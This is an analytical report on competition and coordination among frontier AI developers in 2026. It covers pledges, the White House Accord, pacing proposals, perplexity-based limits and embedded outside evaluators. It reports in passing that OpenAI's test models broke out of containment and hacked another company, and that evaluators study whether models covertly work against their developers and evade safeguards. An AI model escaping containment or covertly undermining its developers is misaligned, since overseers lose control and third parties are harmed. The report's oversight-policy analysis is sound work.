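Even a well-informed and worried developer may race if it trusts its own work more than its rival's. If developer A thinks its own rushed system has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster and developer B's has a 60 percent chance, it may believe that overtaking B halves the danger. B may think the same about A. For such reasons AI Safety Fundamentals, a group that teaches courses on AI risk, lists awareness and assurance as separate remedies. Awareness helps a developer judge its own systems correctly, while assurance gives it credible evidence that others are not building overly risky ones.

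### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its test models had broken out and hacked another company, employees of frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier*, the largest attempt so far to make developers' concerns public. They warned that automated AI research could produce systems too capable for people to understand or control, and that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not call for a pause.

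The statement had 1,171 signatories by the next day and soon had more than 1,200. They included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at the developer Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary.

However, fairly little became common knowledge. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* points out that people could sign without thinking that the time to slow down had come, and without endorsing a particular view of the risks. Their personal comments differ widely. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" and said that people must coordinate to slow it down to survive. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate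 pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful. He signed because he prefers a planned approach to a panicked response in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Schulman wanted developers to start designing them voluntarily, before the government gets involved. A rival reading these comments would learn that many people at other companies want the option to slow down, but not how much danger they see or when they would slow down.

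Support for the statement also varied between developers. Zvi quotes Andrew Trask's count, in which 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees signed, compared with 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. These shares are rough because Trask took the staff numbers from LinkedIn, and Zvi notes that senior people signed at a much higher rate. Zvi also found xAI, now part of SpaceX, conspicuously absent. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies. Meta declined to comment, and Google had not replied when Gold (2026) wrote *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* for CNN.

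Some of these gaps closed in September. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of Amodei publishing an essay calling for one. Elon Musk of SpaceX was among the supporters. By then each company knew what the others' leaders said in public, but still had to judge whether they meant it.

### How dangerous experts think the race is

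The most detailed ratings of the race itself come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts conducted over three rounds in late 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may revise their answers in later rounds. The experts rated the severity of 24 risks from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), each rating only risks within their expertise. One risk was "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states race for advantage and become more likely to release unsafe systems.

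Competition received an average severity rating of 3.49, tied at the top of the list with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. The experts gave it a 16.6 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if organizations and governments took no additional measures against AI risks, and about a 7 percent chance if they made practical and cost-effective efforts. For dangerous capabilities, the estimate fell from 21.5 percent to 12 percent. The experts therefore expected such efforts to reduce the chance of catastrophic harm by more than half for competition, but by less than half for dangerous capabilities.

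That comparison is suggestive at best. Saeri and colleagues described the efforts in a single sentence, so the experts may have imagined different ones, which may not have included coordination among developers. When all the experts chose their three most worrying risks, competition was not among the five chosen most often.

The study's definition of a catastrophe also includes any event that kills more than a million people or costs more than $100 billion. A developer might accept the 16.6 percent figure and still rush, because it could survive many such events and others would bear most of the loss. In the game above, awareness changes A's choice only because A expects to lose everything in a disaster.

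### The five factors in 2026

Danger is only one of the things that affect cooperation. Askell and colleagues derive five factors from a general version of the game, one for trust and one for each of a developer's four payoffs. The table below applies them to the game with a 40 percent chance of disaster, in which A has to be 50 percent sure that B will be careful. In each row after the first, one payoff is 0.3 better and the others are unchanged.

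| Factor | Meaning | Change in the example | Trust A needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | A is more confident that B will be careful | *p* rises | 50% |
| Shared upside | Joint care is worth more | 3 to 3.3 | 40% |
| Low exposure | Being careful alone costs less | 0.6 to 0.9 | 33% |
| Low advantage | Rushing alone gains less | 2.4 to 2.1 | 40% |
| Shared downside | Joint rushing is worth less | 1.2 to 0.9 | 33% |

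In 2019 OpenAI suggested that companies could build trust by revealing how much they invest in safety and by publicly committing to a high standard. Anthropic did something similar in November 2026. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), it postponed the main training run of its next flagship model by at least six weeks and moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety and security. A delay is better evidence of concern than a signed commitment because the developer has to give something up. But Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, acknowledged that smaller research projects continued.

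Askell and colleagues note that trust and distrust can each reinforce themselves, and that a little forgiveness can keep one misread action from leading to escalating suspicion. Trust was still low in December. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) interprets the companies' requests for regulation as a sign that they do not trust one another, or themselves, to control AI in an open race.

A slower race could save developers money. Reed Albergotti, an editor at the news site Semafor, argues that each stronger model costs far more than the last, and that investors would see a clearer path to profit if spending slowed. His view appears in UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, a longer Chinese version of the article on the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 16 percent on the day it announced the delay, but a broker recommended the stock and MSCI added it to an index the same day, so the rise may have had nothing to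 do with the delay.

A careful developer still has a lot to lose if others do not follow. OpenAI's researchers fear that without common safety rules, cautious companies will lose to rivals that ignore the risks. Anthropic could manage a six-week delay, but a longer one might affect its business in the second half of 2027. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, list profit motives among the obstacles to a slowdown, along with domestic and foreign competition and opposition from President Trump.

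**Low advantage.** Askell and colleagues expect developers to gain more from exploiting a rival's restraint when the race is close. This factor looks unfavorable in late 2026 because the leading models are tied on some measures. But the researchers concede that arriving first may be worth little, since later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. A developer that believes this has less reason to rush, even in a close race.

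Awareness of danger acts most directly on **shared downside**, the factor that also seems to have changed the most. Axios reports that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely, and that some want to stop training new ones. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, rejects the call to slow down, but he has a financial interest, since fewer new models would mean fewer orders for his chips.

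Developers may also have other motives for warning the public. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies promote rules they can afford and smaller rivals cannot. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that real capture usually takes years and happens in private, while the debate about AI is public and most people are wary of the industry. Anthropic's delay is harder to explain as capture, since it imposed no cost on rivals. But if Albergotti is right, a company might slow down partly to save money, so a delay does not prove that its leaders fear a disaster.

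### One mistaken developer is enough

Suppose that every developer cares only about the common good, and that none would knowingly take a step that does more harm than good. A dangerous step may still happen, because the most optimistic developer decides. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. In their model, each of *N* agents estimates the value of a step with some random error and takes the step if its estimate is positive. If the step is in fact harmful and each agent has a probability *p* of judging it beneficial, the chance that at least one of them takes it is

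1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Suppose each of five developers has a 20 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous step safe, such as releasing a system that can copy itself to other computers. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one developer makes this mistake is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67 percent. Four developers could test this type of system, find it too dangerous and hold back, and the fifth could still release its version.

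The 67 percent figure assumes that the developers make their mistakes independently. Real developers read the same research and use similar tests, so their errors are likely to coincide. If all five always made the same mistake, the chance would be only 20 percent, and the true figure is probably between the two. But shared errors would also make talking to one another less helpful, because developers who all miss the same problem cannot point it out to each other.

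Better awareness reduces the chance of a mistake, but it has to reach every developer. If five developers each have a 20 percent chance of making the mistake, halving that to 10 percent still leaves a 41 percent chance that at least one of them makes it. Each would need a chance of about 4 percent to bring the combined risk down to the 20 percent of a single developer.

Letting the group decide is much more effective. If the five developers keep their 20 percent error rates but follow a majority vote, the group errs only if at least three of them are wrong, which has a probability of 6 percent under the same assumption of independence. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that agents share their evidence before deciding, or that each demand a stronger case than it would if acting alone. As a precedent, they cite American microbiologists who agreed in 1974 to suspend research on recombinant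 DNA until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, where the scientists agreed on guidelines.

A vote among developers has its own bias. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people never become able to take a step because they judged it harmful from the start. People who refused to build powerful AI systems would have no vote, and the developers who remained would tend to be more optimistic. The public would also have no vote, though it would share the harm.

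The curse can also work against caution. If a pause needs the consent of all five developers and each has a 20 percent chance of wrongly judging it unnecessary, the pause fails 67 percent of the time. A unanimity rule therefore gives the most optimistic developer as much power as having no rule.

Bostrom and colleagues admit that history does not clearly support their advice to conform. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought it wrong. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds on this admission. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful mavericks better than harmful ones, and that earlier societies may have been too deferential for other reasons. In AI, a lone employee who publishes a warning lets others check it, but a lone developer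 that releases a dangerous system may leave them no chance to correct the mistake.

### Belief in AI's power as a reason to race

People who hear that AI may be powerful enough to cause a disaster also hear that it may be enormously valuable to whoever controls it. In the earlier game, suppose a warning convinces A that the chance of disaster is 40 percent instead of 20, but also that the reward for rushing alone is 6 instead of 4. Rushing alone is then worth 6 × 0.6 = 3.6, more than the 3 from joint care, so A still rushes. With the larger reward, joint care is stable only if the chance of disaster exceeds 50 percent.

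Critics of raising the alarm point out that concern about AI helped to create two of the strongest competitors in the AI race, OpenAI and Anthropic. Sam Altman and Elon Musk had both warned publicly about advanced AI before they helped to found OpenAI in 2015. Former OpenAI employees who wanted more attention to safety founded Anthropic in 2021.

New entrants also worsen the unilateralist's curse. A warning might halve the chance that each of five developers mistakenly takes a dangerous step, from 20 percent to 10, but also inspire five more people to start their own companies. The chance that at least one of the ten developers takes the step would then be 65 percent, barely below the original 67.

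Nobody knows how other companies would have behaved without these two, so their founding does not settle the argument. The founders' concern also produced commitments that purely commercial rivals might never have made. In 2018 OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first, and to help it instead. Anthropic showed both effects in November 2026, when it raised $81.3 billion on the stock market and, eleven days later, announced that it had postponed its next big training run.

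An experiment could separate the two effects. Players would run an AI race in which one player's unsafe choice can ruin everyone, unlike the race experiment described earlier, where an unsafe choice endangered only the player who made it. Researchers would tell some groups that disaster is more likely, others that the prize is larger, and others both. They would also vary whether players know their rivals received the same message, since in an assurance game, a public warning should slow the race more than a private one. Letting new players enter would show whether warnings attract competitors.

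Evidence from real developers is harder to interpret because the same events often reveal both danger and capability. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, which showed that OpenAI could not reliably contain them but also that they could find and exploit unknown security flaws. The discovery that a widely used safety test misses serious failures would be more informative, because it would reveal danger without making AI look more valuable. If developers then moved staff and computing power to safety while investment and the number of new companies stayed the same, that would be good evidence that awareness of danger alone makes them more careful.

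## What developers have agreed on pace and safety standards

By early December 2026, the leading American developers had jointly promised to monitor their systems, hire outside auditors and involve their boards, but they had not announced a joint limit on the pace of development. Their leaders had praised the idea of slowing down together, and Anthropic had slowed down somewhat on its own. The leaders' statements did not commit anyone to slowing down, and Anthropic could end its own delay at any time.

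### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 the Biden administration published voluntary commitments by a first group of AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Apple, Palantir and others joined later. The companies promised to test the security of their systems internally and with outside help, to make progress towards sharing information, and to develop technology for detecting AI-generated content. FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* notes that the commitments contained no explicit rules and mostly concerned the future. This makes it hard to tell when a company has broken one. For example, almost any progress towards sharing information would fulfil that promise, and nobody could fine a company that made none.

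According to FedScoop, MIT Technology Review looked into the pledges in the summer of 2024 and found some progress on cybersecurity, insider threats, watermarking, research on societal risks and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Companies still had more to do on public reports about what their systems can do and on ways for outsiders to report problems. Much of the progress was on work that also protects a company's own products, and it is unclear whether the companies acted because of the pledges. When FedScoop asked 16 signatories after the November 2024 election whether they would keep their promises under President Trump, only some said they would. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

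At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes such frameworks as sets of if-then commitments. If a model has a certain dangerous capability, the company must have certain protections in place, and it must delay deployment or development if it needs more time to put them there. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the company would have to make sure customers could not easily get this help from it.

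Two months before the deadline, three leading developers (Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic) had relatively detailed frameworks. All three had published first versions before the Seoul summit, so the promise cannot be the reason they wrote them. The Seoul commitments let each company choose its own thresholds, and Karnofsky observes that companies gave little explanation of how they chose them. All 16 companies could keep the promise while setting different limits, and each could later change its own.

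### Clauses that depend on rivals

Some safety policies also make a developer's conduct depend on what its rivals do. In an early example, OpenAI promised in 2018 to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that was close to success. Most later clauses instead let a developer loosen its safeguards in response to rivals. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, the policy that governs its most dangerous systems, saying it could relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed and announce the adjustment publicly.

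In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. The change came in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and it appears in a list of complaints by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, which Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

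An escape clause can help safety by deterring rivals from rushing. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, if A's policy lets it start rushing soon after B does, B can expect a payoff of only about 2 from rushing instead of 4, and does better with the 3 from joint care. This works only if A has to stay careful for as long as B does. OpenAI's clause comes close to meeting this condition, since the ordinary requirements stay in force until a rival releases something dangerous.

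By contrast, a condition based on a lead would leave two developers with equally capable systems free to carry on, even if each knew that the other was willing to stop. On Epoch's index, the best public models of Anthropic and OpenAI were level in November 2026, so the condition would have required nothing of either company. In the 2013 model, developers also cut the most corners in such close races.

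Anthropic can reply that a developer achieves little by stopping alone, and Gan's model supports this. According to Calvin's list, Anthropic commented after the White House Accord in September that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei was less categorical in November, when he wrote in a footnote to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a company that is not in the lead can still pull others towards better practices, though less powerfully.

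Anthropic has also pledged to slow down if every rival does the same. The blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*, by Tech Trenches, dismisses this as "a pledge that never has to be kept", because one rival will always refuse. Even if no rival refuses, conditional promises are not enough to start a pause. If developers A and B each promise to pause if the other does, both keep their word even if neither ever pauses. They also have to agree on a date or an event that starts the pause.

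### Amodei's plan

On 12 September 2026 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on developers to slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work could keep up. He did not propose to halt training. His plan has three parts:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer gives independent evaluators lasting access to its offices, staff and training processes, much like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this regardless of what others did.
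- **Democratic coordination.** Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei expects that some of this would need an antitrust waiver from the US government.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China, as far as they can verify compliance.

The evaluators are the part of the plan that Anthropic promised to carry out alone. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objects that they let others watch Anthropic but do not slow it down, and that every actual slowdown in the plan depends on somebody else. That description is fair, but Amodei regards the evaluators as the way to verify any later promise about pace.

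Amodei distinguishes several levels of agreement between governments, which Huamani and Chan list in order of difficulty. Governments could most easily ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. Agreeing on tests before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better versions of themselves, would be harder still. Amodei compares this limit to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side its deterrent. Full pacing or a pause, in which governments substantially limit the overall rate of development, would be the hardest. The easier agreements could reduce malevolent control and catch some faulty systems, but only the last two would directly slow the race.

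The plan is also limited by the size of the lead over China. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. But he warns that if democratic countries slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will overtake them. He puts that lead at six to 12 months, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Coordination among American developers could therefore add at most a year, the low end of what he wants. Any more time would have to come from an agreement with China or from measures that lengthen the lead, such as the chip export controls he supports. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is more optimistic about the lead and doubts that Chinese developers would advance the frontier much further on their own. If he is right, American developers could slow down for longer.

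### Endorsement and commitment

Three rivals answered Amodei within hours. Berkowitz gives their replies, which sounded alike but committed their companies to different things:

| Leader | Reply on 12 September | What the reply committed the company to |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" | Embedded evaluators, as at Anthropic |
| Elon Musk, SpaceX | "Dario is right" | Nothing |
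| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The direction is correct, but the details need work | Nothing |

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was not among them. He later called the White House Accord, which sets no limit on speed, a significant positive step.

Altman also said that OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust waiver to address safety. He expected progress to stay rapid but be slower than it could be, because monitoring and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use) take time and money, but he did not say how much slower.

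Musk may have meant pacing the release of new capabilities rather than the research. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. This would protect people from the misuse of released systems but do little about recursive self-improvement, which takes place inside the companies. It would also lengthen the lag between building a capability and deploying it, which makes an agreement on pace harder to keep in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

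The American and Chinese governments, which matter most for the global part of the plan, reacted coldly. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown with the words "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times described the essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told the Associated Press that the necessary cooperation was "highly unrealistic" in the current world. She would rather hold companies responsible for the risks of their technology and limit their data centers' access to electricity and water. These measures need no agreement between rivals, but a government that wants to win the race has little reason to adopt them. The White House has since taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which would be useful in an emergency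 but would not limit the pace of AI development.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to the part of the plan that seems most achievable, because it would let a few powerful companies from one country set the standards and the speed limit for a technology that affects everybody. Gomez has a commercial interest, since Cohere might have to follow rules that its larger competitors wrote, but the objection does not depend on his motives. Companies that agree on a limit will tend to choose one that suits them, and people outside the industry would bear much of the remaining danger. Amodei wants legislation as well. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his argument that companies should set voluntary standards in the meantime because laws take too long.

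### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models are to have four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, with particular attention to cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems
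- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who makes the same check
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees to it that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Their promises do not depend on what rivals do, and a company that breaks them faces no penalty. The Accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that no federal agency supervises compliance and that the text does not name the auditors. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method.

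External testing was already part of the 2023 commitments. The board committee goes beyond what companies promised then, and since 3 December there have also been dates. On that day members of the government's AI task force met representatives of the six companies. The broadcaster CNA, citing the White House, reports these deadlines:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
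| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for introducing internal controls, including checks that models do not access other systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

Outsiders will be able to check some of this easily, such as whether a company has hired an auditor. But the deadlines cover only the existence of teams, standards and meetings, not the results of an audit. A company could hire its auditor on 30 December, learn in February that its controls had missed a serious problem, and still release the system in March without missing a deadline. The companies also promised only to "aim" for a board committee meeting.

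Mondaq's article offers a reasonable defense of this approach against the charge of vagueness. It argues that detailed technical rules could soon be obsolete, and that other industries rely on independent auditors because managers should not be the only judges of their own controls. In banking, however, a regulator can act on what an auditor finds. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told the Associated Press that independent audits would remain "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" until companies fixed their measures and made them public.

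Little of the Accord's program was visibly in place by early December. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. Zvi welcomes this but finds that developers have not granted the full employee-level access they promised, because they have trade secrets to protect.

In Gan's model, even full compliance would not slow the race. The regular meetings on standards could still lead to a limit, and OpenAI suggested one in November.

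### OpenAI's proposed common limit

On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers commit to limits on their models and cross them only after the ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. Reuters' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with ‘perplexity’ as key safety metric* reports that Sam Altman supported the idea. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* adds that he linked the proposal to the standards that companies had promised to develop under the Accord.

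Pachocki wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. If a model assigns probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ to the tokens that actually follow in a test text, then

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*.

A lower number means better predictions. Infobae's *OpenAI propuso que las grandes empresas de IA acuerden límites comunes* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and 0.91 for GPT-4. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability assigned to the right token was 37 percent for GPT-3.5 and 40 percent for GPT-4. Pachocki associates values below 0.8 with powerful abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics, and expects further abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, where the typical probability would be about 50 percent.

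Pachocki's proposal resembles the safety threshold in Fudenberg and Koh's model, since developers could advance only as far as safety work allowed. The threshold in the model rises steadily by itself, but under the proposal somebody would first have to reach a safety milestone, such as developing a successor to the tools that now monitor an AI model's step-by-step reasoning. If nobody did, the limit would amount to a pause.

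Perplexity has serious weaknesses as the basis for a limit. It measures only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Later training and longer reasoning can make a model far more capable without improving its score. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi interprets OpenAI's data as showing little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A limit slightly below GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed most of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025. Scores have improved again since GPT-5.3, so such a limit might restrain developers more now than it would have then.

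Perplexity is also hard to compare across developers, because they use different test texts and divide text into tokens differently. A METR employee who writes as Tenobrus still prefers it to a limit on computing power, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. Pachocki suggested combining perplexity with other measurements, which could cover some of what it misses.

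He did not say where the first limit should lie or when it should take effect. Infobae found no signed agreement and no public answer from another developer by 23 November. OpenAI did publish its own scores, although Pachocki acknowledged that this gives competitors a clearer picture of its position. OpenAI has so far given up nothing by supporting a limit without a number.

### Anthropic's own delays

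Anthropic was not acting under any agreement when it postponed its next big training run from November to January, or when it held back its model Mythos from February to June 2026. Amodei says holding back Mythos probably lost Anthropic much of a lead of several months. The company wanted the training delay to improve alignment and the protection of its model weights, the numbers that a thief would need to copy a model. Amodei said in November that no security incident had prompted it. Mathur reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 more employees to safety and security work and has fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. If the safeguards are still inadequate in January, it plans to wait longer, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

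Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research meant to make later models more capable, but it may use it for safety and security research. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days after a large advance.

How much such a wait slows a developer depends on how much the new model would have sped up its research. If the new model would make capability research 20 percent faster than its predecessor does, a 14-day wait sets the developer back only about two days and a 90-day wait sets it back 15, because researchers keep using the predecessor in the meantime. If the new model would double their speed, the setbacks are 7 and 45 days. The rule therefore slows progress most when AI is accelerating its own development the most, which is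 the situation that worries Amodei. Even a short wait also gives people time to examine the new model before it helps build the next one.

Tech Trenches suspects a commercial motive for the delay because Amodei announced it on 30 November, soon after Anthropic's shares began trading. But the company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, listing it as a risk to investors. Meanwhile it kept releasing products, including Claude Fable 5.2. The blog also objects that only Anthropic knows when it had planned to start the run, decides when it is ready, and draws the line between capability research and safety research during the 14 days.

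The prospectus shows that Anthropic did not invent the delay for the headlines of 30 November. The blog's author accepts that the company probably did move the run, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But the prospectus does not show how long Anthropic would have waited if it had not expected good publicity. Amodei argues that six weeks is substantial because the leading American developers are often only a few months apart. Anthropic's autumn releases are not evidence against him, because a delay in pretraining affects later models.

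In September, David Sacks implied that OpenAI and Anthropic were acting out of self-interest when he challenged them to pace themselves without waiting for the government. Anthropic's delay partly meets that challenge, but it doesn't commit Anthropic to any particular pace after January, and its rivals have no duty to match the delay.

Amodei's proposed legislation would add the penalty that the existing agreements lack. Authorities could block a model's release, internal use or training if the risk were unacceptable or if its safeguards did not match its capabilities. States could set stricter rules in most cases, and companies that complied would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness. Zvi supports the outline but doubts that its risk reports and tests would have much effect. Anthropic already keeps a compliance document for a Californian safety law separate from its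 own policy, and he expects that a company could write whatever the law required without changing its conduct. Evaluators inside the company would be harder to satisfy with paperwork. If they published their view of Anthropic's safeguards before the postponed run begins, outsiders would not have to rely on the company's own claim that it was ready.

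## How developers could check that rivals keep an agreement

If Anthropic and its rivals agreed on a pace, each would need evidence of which training runs the others have under way, how much computing power they use, how capable their unreleased models are, and how much work they put into safety. Evidence about only one of these is not enough, because a developer could start no new run and still make an existing model much more capable through further training, or hire a large safety team and give it hardly any chips. A company's own statements are weak evidence, especially if the company is behind. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* describes how pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide the limitations of its 737 Max, and people died as a result.

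### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators embedded in a developer can see the most, because they can follow a model from training to release. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR may question them in public.

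Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, depends on Anthropic for money. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Rivals have good reason to agree with the letter, because an evaluator that could lose a large contract has a motive to overlook a breach.

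METR has already estimated how fast Anthropic is improving its models, in a separate assessment that began before the embedding. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power and headcount. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

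An agreement on pace would need measurements of this kind, but this one is too imprecise to enforce a tight limit. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. If an agreement allowed 1.5 times the earlier rate, METR's best estimate would indicate a breach, but Anthropic could reply that the true figure might be 1.3. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure, so the problem may get worse.

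Tests of public models would have missed much of what METR saw. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the models that sped up Anthropic's development were unreleased, and one had finished training in July. It was still internal when METR reported on 5 November, more than three months later. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a lag like this makes cheating more attractive.

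Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about the division. Gan's common rule limits the share of computing power that goes to capability research, so nobody could enforce it without this kind of check.

The public also saw little of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap for going faster.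 The concern is reasonable, but the rivals who might use those details are also the ones who would have to be convinced that Anthropic was keeping an agreement.

Evaluators could solve this problem by giving rivals a verdict without the evidence. Anthropic's terms would probably allow that, because METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions. Rivals would then have to trust METR. It takes no payment from the companies it assesses, and it announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But one member of METR's team at Anthropic discussed a role with the company and declined its job offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this member's work. An evaluator that works at several developers also becomes a target for spies. Earlier in 2026, attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models, although METR believes they reached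 nothing sensitive.

### Narrower access at OpenAI

Sam Altman had promised evaluators at OpenAI the same employee-like access. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations, which Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes:

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
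| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | One run, and a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

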